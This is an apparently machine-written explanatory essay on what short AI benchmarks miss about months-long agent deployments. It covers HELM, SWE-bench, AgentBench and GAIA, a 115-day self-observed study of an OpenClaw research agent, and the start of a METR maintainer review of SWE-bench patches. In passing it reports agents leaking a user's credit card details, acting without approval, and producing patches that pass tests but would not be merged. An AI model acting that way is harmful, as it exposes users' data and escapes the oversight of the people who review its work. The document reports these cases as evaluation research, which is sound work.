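# What short AI benchmarks leave out about months-long deployments, and what telemetry should record

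## Four benchmarks and what a months-long deployment adds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, and AI companies publish scores when they release a new model. The tasks are usually short, such as answering an exam question, fixing a bug or looking up a fact. The system attempts one task, gets a score and starts the next task afresh. Each run through a single task is called an episode.

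Many of the systems that researchers now test this way are agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It issues a command or a search, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. The software around the model, called the harness, connects it to its tools, stores its memory, supplies its instructions and sets its limits. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that most agent benchmarks don't separate the model from the harness, so a reader cannot tell which one produced the score.

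Organisations also use agents for months at a time. A deployment is the continuing use of an AI system in real work, with its users, tools, memory and rules. The people who run one want to know whether colleagues accept the agent's work, whether that work lasts, how many hours it takes to check, what goes wrong, and whether anyone can later reconstruct what the agent did. Benchmark scores answer few of these questions, and the reasons differ across four well-known benchmarks, HELM, SWE-bench, AgentBench and GAIA.

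### What the four benchmarks measure

HELM is the oldest of the four and the only one that tests models alone, without tools or a harness. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes its object as "the language model, not a scenario-specific system". The team tested 30 models under the same conditions to make language models more transparent. For each item, such as a multiple-choice anatomy question whose correct answer is "homeostasis", the test software builds a new prompt, which may include a few solved examples, and the model returns text. Nothing carries over to the next item. The unit that HELM scores is a model on a scenario, meaning a use such as answering questions or summarising news. Instead of a single scoring rule, HELM has seven kinds of measure (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency). The team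 chose 16 core scenarios and obtained results for 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measure.

The HELM scores from 2022 describe models that nobody would now choose, but researchers still use the framework. *VHELM* (2024) extends it to models that read images as well as text. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used HELM-lite, a version with ten scenarios, because the full set of 42 takes much more computing. MedHELM, a medical offshoot, covers routine clinical tasks. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested on MedHELM wrote clinical notes well but struggled with administrative work.

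SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a programmer's job. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies and all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. At least one test must have failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the rest of the software still works.

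One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx formatted a heading wrongly whenever a certain setting was on. A model the team had trained for the benchmark edited the right function, but its patch treated the setting as if it were always on. The patch failed a test with the setting off, so the task counted as failed. The next task began from a different snapshot of code.

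Jimenez and colleagues presented SWE-bench as a realistic testbed that would push models towards practical use. They also warned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, because the models' patches were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files and the model wrote a patch from them, so it was hardly working as an agent.

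SWE-bench has since gained variants. Yehudai and colleagues describe SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked by hand after audits found faults in the original, as the de facto standard for software agents. They also describe SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 harder tasks from 41 projects, and report that models score below 25% on it. That figure comes from the 2025 paper that introduced SWE-bench Pro, so it doesn't show how models perform in late 2026.

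*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in the strict sense, using eight environments, including a Linux operating system, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a simulated web shop. In one operating-system task, the agent must make all the files in a directory read-only except its own. It types commands, reads the output, and has eight rounds by default to finish. A series of scripts then checks the answer or the state of the machine, and the agent succeeds only if every script passes. Each problem gets a new container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, and the prompt includes the phrase "a new problem in a new OS".

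Because the eight environments differ a good deal in difficulty, Liu and colleagues divided a model's score in each one by the mean score of all the models they tested, then averaged the eight ratios. GPT-4 succeeded on 78% of household tasks, where the mean was 13%, a ratio of 6. In the web shop it scored 61.1 against a mean of 30.7, a ratio of about 2. Its overall score of 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average of 27 models from 2023. Liu and colleagues fixed those means as permanent weights, so a model that runs AgentBench today is still scored relative to the average of those 2023 models.

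Liu and colleagues offered AgentBench as a standard test for language models acting as agents and hoped it would help others build better agents. Researchers still use its environments. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), for example, tests agents in the household, operating-system, database and web-browsing environments. For ranking general-purpose agents, Yehudai and colleagues point to newer projects, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which gathers several benchmarks on one platform, and Harbor and Exgentic, two frameworks that can run the same harness across different benchmarks.

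*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions meant to be simple for people to understand but tedious to answer. One asks for the enrolment of a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. The scoring program checks only whether the final answer matches the correct one, allowing for small differences of format. Human annotators took between 6 and 17 minutes per question, depending on difficulty, and were right 92% of the time. GPT-4 with plugins, the add-on tools that ChatGPT then offered, was right 15% of the time. Mialon and colleagues wrote that a system able to solve GAIA would be a milestone in AI research.

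Each GAIA question starts from a fresh prompt, but web pages change or vanish and can't be reset, so Mialon and colleagues expected the benchmark to decay. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that even over a short period, live search results are one reason the same agent may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Scores on GAIA have risen a lot. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on the 165 questions with public answers, which Claude Opus 4 achieved for $666. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within a point of that for $122. Several generations of models have followed, so the best score to date is at least 64.8%. By July 2026, Yehudai and colleagues considered the easier questions saturated, meaning that good systems get nearly all of them right. The successor, Gaia2, puts the agent on a simulated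 phone with email, messages and a calendar, and adds ambiguous requests, deadlines and other agents.

These four benchmarks fall short of deployment in different ways. A model tested with HELM takes no actions, so there is no work process to follow. A SWE-bench run produces an artifact, a finished piece of work that someone could identify and follow, but no maintainer reviews the patch and no later task builds on it. In AgentBench the agent changes the state of a machine, but the next problem starts on a different one. In GAIA the agent can read a changing web but not act on it. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, partly to avoid spamming real websites. They also did not score the trace, the ordered record of what the agent did. One could follow SWE-bench patches after the tests, or keep one AgentBench machine running from problem to problem,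 but no similar extension would turn HELM's exam questions into work.

### What changes when the work goes on for months

The most obvious addition is memory. An agent that keeps notes will use in June what it wrote in March, including its mistakes. The record of a research agent followed for 115 days shows how much those notes can come to contain. Yehudai and colleagues list several newer tests in which an agent works across many sessions and can draw on earlier ones, and they report that current methods still have trouble staying consistent over long periods. These tests close part of the gap, but they use sessions written by the designers.

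The system also changes during a deployment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with teams that run agents for real users, that a newer model can break a workflow whose prompts and checks were fitted to the old one. For this reason, one team kept old models running beside the new ones. A six-month deployment may therefore consist of several systems in succession, and an average over the six months may not accurately describe any of them.

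People change as well. Users learn which requests work and stop making the others. A reviewer who has approved fifty good reports may read the next one less closely, and a colleague who once had to clean up after the agent may redo everything it delivers. Either habit would change the deployment's results even if the agent stayed the same.

The benchmarks also leave out tasks that nobody specified. The SWE-bench team kept 2,294 of about 90,000 proposed code changes, around 2.5%. Each change had to resolve a written issue, include tests and already be accepted by the maintainers. This filter is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes most of what a programmer does in a week. The GAIA team had to correct or drop 32% of their draft questions, largely because a question could have more than one right answer. They acknowledged that a real user would ask a vaguer question, and that a useful assistant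 would then cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one, but they found this hard to score.

A months-long deployment also adds human review. People read, correct, approve and reject the agent's work, and any account of what the agent saves should include their hours. In a benchmark episode, a program does all the scoring at almost no cost.

Finally, some results appear late. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance work whose errors came to light only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. In code, Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human patches often improved a project's structure in ways that prevented future problems, while the models solved only the immediate problem. Both kinds of patch can pass the same tests when they are written, and any difference appears when someone next has to change that part of the program.

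### Workflow, governance and reproducibility

A deployment adds three groups of outcomes. All are longitudinal, meaning they can be seen only by following the same system, people or work over weeks or months.

A workflow outcome is what happens to the work, and to people's time, once an organisation receives an agent's output. When a software team merges an agent's code changes, for example, workflow outcomes include the share of those changes still in place after three months and the hours reviewers spent on them. SWE-bench evaluates code changes before any review or merging, so it measures neither outcome.

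Governance outcomes concern whether the checks on an agent take place and whether they work. At one company that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent investigates faults in running software and recommends a fix, and an engineer decides whether to apply it. How often engineers reject the recommendations is a governance outcome, as is any action the agent takes without approval. A success rate can hide such outcomes completely. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a web-agent benchmark that gave a score of zero to both an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a user's credit card details.

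A reproducibility outcome is whether someone can later establish what the agent did and get the same result again. The GAIA paper reports a failure of this kind. Mialon and colleagues picked ChatGPT plugins by hand for each question, but the plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store. The researchers therefore called their figure for GPT-4 with plugins an estimate of its potential "rather than an easily reproducible result". Repeating a given run is presumably harder over months of use, with more tools and no researcher keeping notes, than it was within this single research project.

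### The case for benchmarks

None of this makes benchmarks a poor substitute for watching deployments. For several purposes they are better, and for one they have no rival.

The first difference between a benchmark and a deployment is control. On SWE-bench, two models attempt the same 2,294 issues and are graded by the same tests. In a company, each task arrives once, and whoever handles it changes the situation for whoever comes next. Nobody observes how the same work would have gone without the agent. Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of the deployed systems in their survey had been compared with an alternative that used no agent. Teams they interviewed explained that the old process often mixed human procedures with legacy software, which left no clearly separate component to measure against.

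HELM shows the value of a shared test procedure, without which two laboratories could in good faith publish very different scores for the same model. Before HELM, the average model had public results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. Liang and colleagues raised the coverage to 96%. They also found that apparently minor choices in how a test is run can affect scores more than the differences between models do. OPT, an open model from Meta, scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when each possible answer came in its own prompt, and 30.2% when all the answers came together, as in an exam.

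Benchmarks are also cheap for what they deliver. The full HELM evaluation, with 30 models and 4,939 runs, cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours. A field study of 30 models in 30 comparable companies would cost far more and might be impossible to arrange. When an agent deletes the wrong files in a test container, no one loses anything. Developers can also use the results to identify faults that need different fixes. In AgentBench, 53.3% of runs on database tasks ended because the model broke the required format, while 67.9% of runs on knowledge-graph tasks ran out of turns.

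Nothing can replace benchmarks for deciding whether to release a system, because deployment data exist only after that decision. Any earlier evidence has to come from tests of some kind, and a test with known answers is the easiest to defend.

The strength of this case depends on what a score is used to support. A bad score is often useful for ruling a system out, since an agent that cannot fix a well-described bug with tests attached is unlikely to do better with a vague complaint. Even that inference needs care, as the two results for OPT show. A good score supports less, partly because it may reflect exposure to the test material. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* explored this risk by training "cheating" models on the test questions of HELM-lite. Even without such exposure, a high score does not establish external validity, the degree to which the result holds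 outside the test setting. Repeated runs can reveal an agent that succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next, but they don't test review, memory or late consequences.

### How rarely evaluations follow agents over time

Benchmarks cover the period before release, and few other studies cover the months after it. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, searched for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied ways of evaluating agents. Two reviewers screened 138 papers, kept 84, and recorded whether each contained any measure of a given type. Technical measures such as accuracy or speed appeared in 83% of the papers, safety and governance measures in 53%, human-centred measures such as trust or fit with existing work in 30%, and economic measures in 30%.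 Only 15% of the papers combined technical and human-centred measures, and only 5%, or about four papers, had any longitudinal dimension.

The 5% is a share of published papers, so it is weak evidence of what companies do in private, as the review acknowledges. The percentages may also overstate how many papers use human-centred measures, because a paper with one question about trust would count as using them. The search ended in April 2025, and much work on agents has appeared since. The exact share is therefore less certain than the order of the categories, though the count of four papers in 84 would have to be very wrong for the practice to be common.

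Jafari Meimandi and colleagues go further and argue that this imbalance has led to failed deployments in health care, finance and retail. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Their cases come from other publications and include a drive-through ordering system and a delivery company's chatbot, which are quite different from the agents the review covers. The cases show that systems with good test results can disappoint, but they don't establish that a longer evaluation would have predicted the trouble.

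Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in American health care in the second half of 2025 and similarly concluded that prevailing benchmarks leave out trust, fit with clinical routines and risk management. The two studies share several authors, and the second cites the first for its figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

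### How companies run and check their agents

The study by Pan and colleagues gives the best view of what happens instead. Between April and November 2025, they conducted 20 case studies through interviews and received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. The main results are based on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

In 68% of the deployed systems they found, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 20 case-study teams, 16 used workflows whose sequence people had set in advance. Teams deliberately limited their agents because reliability was their main difficulty. Some let agents only read data and write reports, and others made them work in a sealed environment until their output had passed checks.

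Human evaluation was also the most common way to check the systems. Among those whose builders answered the question, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, and many did. In the case studies, every team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In some of these, the model gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a sample of the high-scoring ones. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a system.

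The 68% is about 41 of 60 systems, and the 74% is about 23 of 31. Both samples are much smaller than the 306 people in the paper's summary might suggest. The authors recruited through conferences, online courses and their own professional networks, and companies that were unwilling to talk are missing. The figures also describe 2025. Agents have become more capable since then, and the limit of ten steps is the finding most likely to be out of date.

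Supervision of this kind still produces a steady stream of judgements on real work, as when an engineer accepts a recommendation, a clinician corrects a form, or an expert overrules the automatic judge. A team that stored each of these decisions, along with the agent's version and the number of outputs nobody checked, would already have much of the material for a longitudinal evaluation. Outcomes that appear after the review are harder to capture. Coding teams could at least rerun their tests, but most other teams had no similarly quick signal and often recorded nothing more about the work after approving it that day.

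## A research agent followed for 115 days

In May 2026 Anas Alzahrani, a physician-scientist, wrote up 115 days of work with an AI agent, from January 31 to May 25. The work covered manuscripts, teaching material, software and LinkedIn drafts. Alzahrani built the setup, used it, corrected it and analysed its logs, so this is a self-observed case study with one participant. It tries to measure most of the outcomes that benchmarks leave out, and Alzahrani published enough of the counting rules for readers to see what was counted.

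The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, messaging apps and other tools. OpenClaw keeps running between conversations, starts scheduled jobs by itself and stores its memory as ordinary text files. Alzahrani's installation had 502 files related to memory, 17 directories for agents with different roles, and 57 skill files with written instructions for procedures the agent may need again. It also had safety rules, including a checklist for actions that reach the outside world. The study measures the whole deployment, including the researcher, the software and the rules, rather than the agent alone.

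Alzahrani justifies doing this by arguing that researchers usually evaluate language models on benchmarks or in short conversations, which don't measure longitudinal workflow, governance, reproducibility or cost per artifact. The paper cites HELM, SWE-bench, AgentBench and GAIA. The claim holds up well for the first three outcomes, even against newer benchmarks that draw on real use. *RealClawBench* (2026), for example, has 281 cases built from developers' actual OpenClaw sessions, but its harness restores the workspace for each case and stops the agent after 600 seconds.

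The claim is too broad on cost, because anyone can divide the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's cost for a GAIA run by the number of correct answers. But nobody needed those answers, and Alzahrani wants to know the cost of a finished manuscript version or a working app, which no benchmark's cost figures include.

### PARE-M and its formulas

Alzahrani organises the measurements in a framework called PARE-M (Persistent Agentic Research Environment Measurement). Its six parts are architecture, utilization, artifact production, resource use, reproducibility and governance. Its main rule is that every metric needs a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a computation rule. For the simplest case, the share of active days, Alzahrani found recoverable records from the main agent on 96 of the 115 days in the window, or 83.5%.

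The computation rule does more work in the estimate of active time. Logs contain moments, not durations, so Alzahrani sorts all the timestamps, takes the gap between each one and the next, and cuts any gap longer than 30 minutes down to 30. The sum is the active time:

active time = sum of min(gap, cap)

Suppose the log has entries at 9:00, 9:10, 9:50 and 14:00, so the gaps are 10, 40 and 250 minutes. Capping each gap at 30 minutes gives 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 minutes, while capping each at 60 gives 10 + 40 + 60 = 110 minutes. On the real log, the 30-minute cap gives 579.7 hours and the 60-minute cap gives 674.1 hours, which is 16% more.

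Neither figure measures the researcher's working time, as Alzahrani notes. A scheduled job that fired every half hour would make a whole night count as active while the researcher slept, but an afternoon spent reading the agent's draft on paper would add at most one capped gap.

Two further counts come from the agent's memory notes. Alzahrani's rules found 482 "output-proxy events", which are notes that some piece of work was finished or delivered, and 889 events that concern failures, checks, corrections or rules. The paper divides both by active days and gets 5.02 outputs and 9.26 governance events per active day. Other denominators are just as easy to compute from the published numbers:

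| Denominator | Outputs (482) | Governance events (889) |
|---|---|---|
| 115 calendar days | 4.19 per day | 7.73 per day |
| 96 active days | 5.02 per day | 9.26 per day |
| 579.7 active hours (30-minute cap) | 0.83 per hour | 1.53 per hour |
| 674.1 active hours (60-minute cap) | 0.72 per hour | 1.32 per hour |

All of these rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per calendar day measures output over the whole period, including idle days. The rate per active day covers only days on which the agent ran, so it rises when the same work is done on fewer days. A second researcher who logged 482 outputs on only 60 of the 115 days would have a rate of 8.03 per active day, despite having logged the same number of outputs as Alzahrani by May 25. Comparing two deployments by hourly rate is even riskier, because the choice of cap alone changes Alzahrani's rate by about 14%.

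An average over 115 days also hides changes during that period. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes a longer trial of an agent in smart glasses, in which participants at first asked mostly about news, weather and products. Weeks later, when the agent had more notes and skills, they asked for pre-meeting briefings that combined their calendar, email and lab notes. If Alzahrani's use shifted in a similar way, five outputs a day in February and five in May would be different kinds of work. The 115-day study plots its counts over time, but its headline rates are averages.

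### Gaps in the logs

The activity figures are based on the 75,671 records left after Alzahrani removed duplicates, which arise because OpenClaw keeps overlapping records in several places. Alzahrani identified duplicates by event identifier where there was one, and otherwise by features such as the time, the role and the start of the text. Of 4,309 files from the main agent's sessions, Alzahrani could parse 3,194, or 74%. Some of the others may never have held messages, but the record count is best read as a minimum.

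The parsed records include 8,059 messages in the "user" role, about 84 per active day, and 23,710 in the "assistant" role. Alzahrani may not have typed all the user messages. According to OpenClaw's *Session Management Deep Dive*, the software itself sometimes sends the model a user message, for instance to tell it to save its notes. The share of the 8,059 that came from a person is unknown.

The logs hold 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 tool-call events, although each result should follow from a call. The storage format probably explains the gap. In early 2026, OpenClaw wrote its transcripts with a component from Pi, another open-source agent. In Pi's *Session File Format*, each tool result is a separate message, while a call is a block inside an assistant message, which may contain several. A program that counts messages by type will therefore find every result but miss most of the calls.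 The 2,385 events may come from another part of the logs. This explanation is an inference from the file format and would need to be checked against Alzahrani's files.

The mismatch affects any error rate calculated from these numbers. If 100 tool calls had failed, the same agent doing the same work would have a failure rate of 4.2% with the smaller number as the denominator and 0.5% with the larger.

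The token counts cover even less of the period, only May 1 to May 25. Alzahrani took them only from records in which the software marked a model's turn as complete, which gives 627 turns. Dividing these tokens by the 482 outputs, which were collected over all 115 days, would mix two time windows and break PARE-M's own rule.

According to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, the current version of the recorder that produces these completion records deletes complete runs older than 14 days and limits total storage. Anyone repeating this months-long study today would therefore have to copy the logs elsewhere as it went. The current list of event types also includes separate runtime events for tool calls and results, which the list published in May 2026 did not, so a count of tool calls could jump after an update even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

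### Outputs, files and abandoned work

The 482 outputs are notes, and the agent wrote at least some of them. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the agent records durable facts in dated files as it works. The software also prompts the agent to save notes shortly before condensing a long conversation. The number of notes therefore depends partly on how long the conversations run. Alzahrani describes the daily files as written by both the human and the agent, and warns that they are not raw telemetry.

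To find outputs in these notes, Alzahrani proposes families of keywords. Some describe making things ("drafted", "generated"), others software work ("fixed", "deployed"), checks ("verified", "build passed") or delivery ("submitted", "sent"). The rules leave out pure discussion, repeated notes about the same artifact unless there is a materially new version, and files that a build process generated automatically. These exclusions are sensible, but the rules still count very different things equally. A LinkedIn draft and a deployed app are one output each. A manuscript with six substantial revisions can count six times. And a note that the agent "deployed" an app shows that the agent or Alzahrani believed it was done, but not whether the app worked a week later or whether anybody used it.

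Counting files instead would avoid relying on anyone's notes, but file counts can misrepresent how time was spent. The supplement lists 39 manuscript files, 54 content drafts, 37 scripts and 1,488 teaching files, among others. Teaching files make up 77% of the 1,933 files in that list, probably because one guide or slide deck brings many images and generated files with it, rather than because Alzahrani spent most of the period preparing lessons. For every category, the supplement gives the number of actual artifacts as "pending audit".

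*The Hidden Footprint* (2026) examined the storage of an agent that prepares price quotes for a supply-chain business. One complete task left 131 MB on disk, of which the delivered artifacts took up 2.6 MB, or 2%. Most of the rest was logs and uploaded input. This shows why a full disk is poor evidence of productive work, but the figure measures bytes in a single task and doesn't give a correction factor for Alzahrani's files.

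The count leaves out abandoned work. Alzahrani acknowledges this and proposes that the next version separate finished artifacts from attempted or abandoned ones. Without that separation, readers can't calculate a success rate, because the 482 outputs could have come from 500 attempts or from 2,000. The omitted work can be substantial. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the money spent on 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, went to exploration that failed. A physician's teaching slides probably involve fewer failed attempts than those tasks, but the published counts don't show whether they do.

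### The 889 governance events

The supplement divides governance events into five proposed classes and names the work that each still needs:

| Class | What happens | Examples | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Someone or something checks an action before or after it | Build test, check of a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) | The exact denominator |
| Correction | A detected error gets fixed | Wrong default score, faulty login code | A second sample for coding |
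| Protocol | A lasting rule joins the instructions | Checklist for external actions | A distinction between new and repeated rules |
| Safety | Someone prevents or corrects a potentially harmful disclosure or action | Handling of credentials | Removal of identifying details before release |
| Failure | A completed action has a wrong or unwanted result | Duplicate sends, bad DOI, broken deployment | A grade of severity |

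The total of 889 combines all five. The supplement warns beneath this table against using the number as a rate until someone has classified the events, but the paper reports 9.26 of them per active day.

The supplement is right, because a rise from nine events a day to twelve could mean that the agent was making more mistakes, which would be bad, or that Alzahrani had added a routine check before every deployment, which would probably be good. Alzahrani interprets the total as "governance accumulation", which is generous because the total includes broken deployments and duplicate sends.

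One incident can also produce several events. Suppose the agent puts a bad DOI into a manuscript. A check finds it, the agent replaces it, and Alzahrani adds a rule that the agent must look up every DOI. The notes could then contain a failure, a verification, a correction and a protocol event. An attentive user would record more events than a careless one with the same agent.

The governance count probably overlaps with the output count. The keywords for outputs include "fixed", "verified" and "smoke test", but fixes and smoke tests (quick checks that a program runs at all) are also examples of corrections and verifications. A note such as "fixed the login bug, deployed the app, smoke test passed" fits both lists. The memory files have 1,423 dated sections. If each event corresponds to one section and the two counts don't overlap, 482 and 889 would together account for 96% of the sections.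 That would leave hardly any for plans, preferences or ordinary discussion, so some double counting seems likely.

Even an accurate count of protocol events would show only that rules exist. OpenClaw warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval but "does not enforce policy", and directs users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits. A rule in a text file works only if the model reads and follows it. Finding out whether the checklist for external actions had any effect would require counting those actions and how many went through the checklist.

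Alzahrani's proposed remedy is independent coding, in which someone other than the author reads a sample of the notes and assigns the classes. With two coders who work separately, one can also measure how clear the classes are. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p with the agreement q that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If two coders sorted 200 notes and agreed on 160 of them, p would be 0.80. If chance agreement were 0.30, kappa would be 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. A much lower value would suggest that the definitions overlap too much to use. Kappa could well be that low here, because a potential disclosure that someone corrects fits both the correction class and the safety class.

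Coding would also show how many events the keywords missed and how many they picked up wrongly. Automatic rules can miss many cases. *After the Party* (2026) tested security scanners against a reference standard, using skills that people share for OpenClaw. The scanners' sensitivity, the share of true problems they found, ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%, and a majority vote among them was no substitute for the reference. This is a reason not to assume that the keywords found most of the events, although the percentages don't carry over to the 889 because scanning code for threats is a different task from finding corrections in a diary.

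Coders would still see only what the notes contain. If the agent sent a wrong file and nobody noticed, there would be no note to code. An auditor could look for such cases by checking a sample of actions from the logs, whether or not anyone had written about them.

### Cost per token and cost per artifact

The study's main economic argument begins with the tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and by which providers usually charge. An agent sends the model a great deal of text again and again, because each call includes the instructions and the conversation so far. Providers can keep a processed copy of this repeated text in a cache and charge less for reading it back. In May, Alzahrani's records show 73,950,305 tokens, divided as follows:

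| Kind of token | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read from cache | 61,278,669 | 82.9% |
| New input | 10,697,394 | 14.5% |
| Written to cache | 1,219,609 | 1.6% |
| Output | 754,633 | 1.0% |

Alzahrani concludes that the workflow was "cache-dominant" because only one token in a hundred was new text from the model, so the token total mostly reflects how much context the agent reused. For this reason, Alzahrani suggests that the economic unit for persistent agents may shift from cost per token to cost per completed artifact.

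This is a good argument against judging such a system by its token total, and prices strengthen it. An example in the current edition of Pi's *Session File Format* prices 50,000 cache-read tokens at $0.015. At that rate, May's cache reads would have cost about $18. That figure is only an illustration, because most of Alzahrani's tokens went through a different provider, but it shows that cache reads can make up 83% of the tokens and a much smaller share of the bill.

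The cache share also varied by provider. About 93% of the tokens went through OpenAI's Codex service, where 84.1% were cache reads. The share was 35.2% on the Anthropic route, which handled far fewer tokens. The 82.9% figure therefore describes one person's use of mainly one service in one month, and switching providers could change it even if the work stayed the same.

Alzahrani also reports that turns with more cache reads tended to have more output tokens. The correlation was 0.47 between the logarithms of the counts and 0.70 between their ranks. Alzahrani takes this as support for the view that large outputs arise in long, context-heavy work, but the explanation may be more mechanical. A completed turn averaged about 118,000 tokens and may include several calls to the model, and each extra call adds both cache reads and output. Output tokens also don't measure the artifacts produced,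 since a long, useless answer would strengthen the correlation as much as a good manuscript section.

The token data show why a cost per artifact would be useful, but they don't provide one. The study reports spending of about $1,961 over the 115 days, which works out to $4.07 for each of the 482 outputs. Readers may want to compare that with what an assistant would charge to draft a teaching guide.

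The spending total in the numerator is incomplete. It comes from a summary, which Alzahrani calls preliminary, in the agent's memory and cost-tracking notes. The server invoice was not available locally, and the billing pages for OpenAI and a database service were inaccessible. OpenClaw's own cost field could not replace these records, because OpenClaw describes it as an estimate that may be absent, not as the provider's bill. Some of the spending may also have been on subscriptions, which cost the same each month regardless of how many outputs the agent produces.

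The largest omission is probably Alzahrani's own time. The study did not measure it, so the hours used here are hypothetical. One hour of supervision per active day, at an assumed $50 an hour, would add $4,800 and bring the cost per output to about $14. Three hours a day would bring it to about $34. Either amount would exceed every fee in the ledger.

The 482 items in the denominator range from LinkedIn drafts to deployed software, so the average cost doesn't describe any one kind of item. One merit of the calculation is that the $1,961 presumably includes fees for failed attempts. Counting only the runs behind finished work would understate the cost of producing it.

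The choice of such a boundary can change a result a great deal. Creadore and Woakz (2026) found this in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, an audit of measurements of Praxa, an agent system. A test of compaction, the step that condenses an earlier conversation, had reported that the next call to the model needed 94.39% less input. When they also counted the call that triggered the compaction, the saving across the two calls was 46.54%, although both figures were calculated correctly.

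Calculating a meaningful cost per artifact would require choosing one kind of artifact, such as a manuscript version, and a test of completion, such as the co-authors' agreement to submit it. The calculation would then add up the fees and human hours for every attempt, including failed ones. OpenClaw can supply some of the fee data automatically, but people have to report the hours and the co-authors' decision.

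### What one self-observed case can establish

Alzahrani acknowledges the risk of a favourable interpretation. There is also a commercial interest, because Alzahrani is associated with two research-methodology projects, Aqrab.ai and Coefficients Health Analytics, and the file counts include 119 files from Aqrab's website. Alzahrani discloses this in the paper and says the files are not evidence of commercial performance.

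The study can't show that the agent saved time or improved the research, because nobody knows what Alzahrani would have produced from January to May without it. It also can't show what is typical, because a physician who runs a private server with 17 agent directories is not an average user, and OpenClaw had received its current name only the day before observation began.

Other findings need only one participant, because a single example shows that something can happen. The supplement describes an agent sending things twice, supplying a bad DOI and breaking a deployment during real work, so a larger study should have categories for such events. The case also shows that one person can recover a record of activity on 96 days from a consumer agent's ordinary files, without special instruments. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study,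 independently found that OpenClaw's session files preserve messages, tool use and traces of the model's reasoning.

Keeping a record of an agent's work does not guarantee that the work can be repeated. Alzahrani had a 5.4 GB backup with a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, but had not verified that the system could be restored from it. Gruber and Hilgert add that the same inputs can leave different traces, so even a perfect backup would be of limited help to someone trying to re-run the agent.

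The case is most useful as a trial of the measurements. The eightfold gap between tool results and tool calls, the overlap between outputs and corrections, and the mismatch between 25 days of tokens and 115 days of outputs are faults that a study of 500 users could repeat on a larger scale. Finding them here took little effort. The records also don't show whether an editor, a student or a colleague accepted any of the 482 outputs, and better parsing won't supply that information.

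## Patches that pass SWE-bench tests but would not be merged

Open-source contributors usually submit a patch as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to a project's official code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for that code, reviews the proposal and then merges it, asks for changes or closes it. SWE-bench leaves out this review. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these patches.

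### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR used patches from earlier runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch had tested many models on SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of the benchmark, and METR took the results of five from mid-2024 to September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

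Maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests, by METR's counts for each model. The other 31 match the number of failing patches that maintainers read as a separate check. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, so that reviewers could work on GitHub as they normally do. It told them that people had written some of the patches, but not who or what had written each one.

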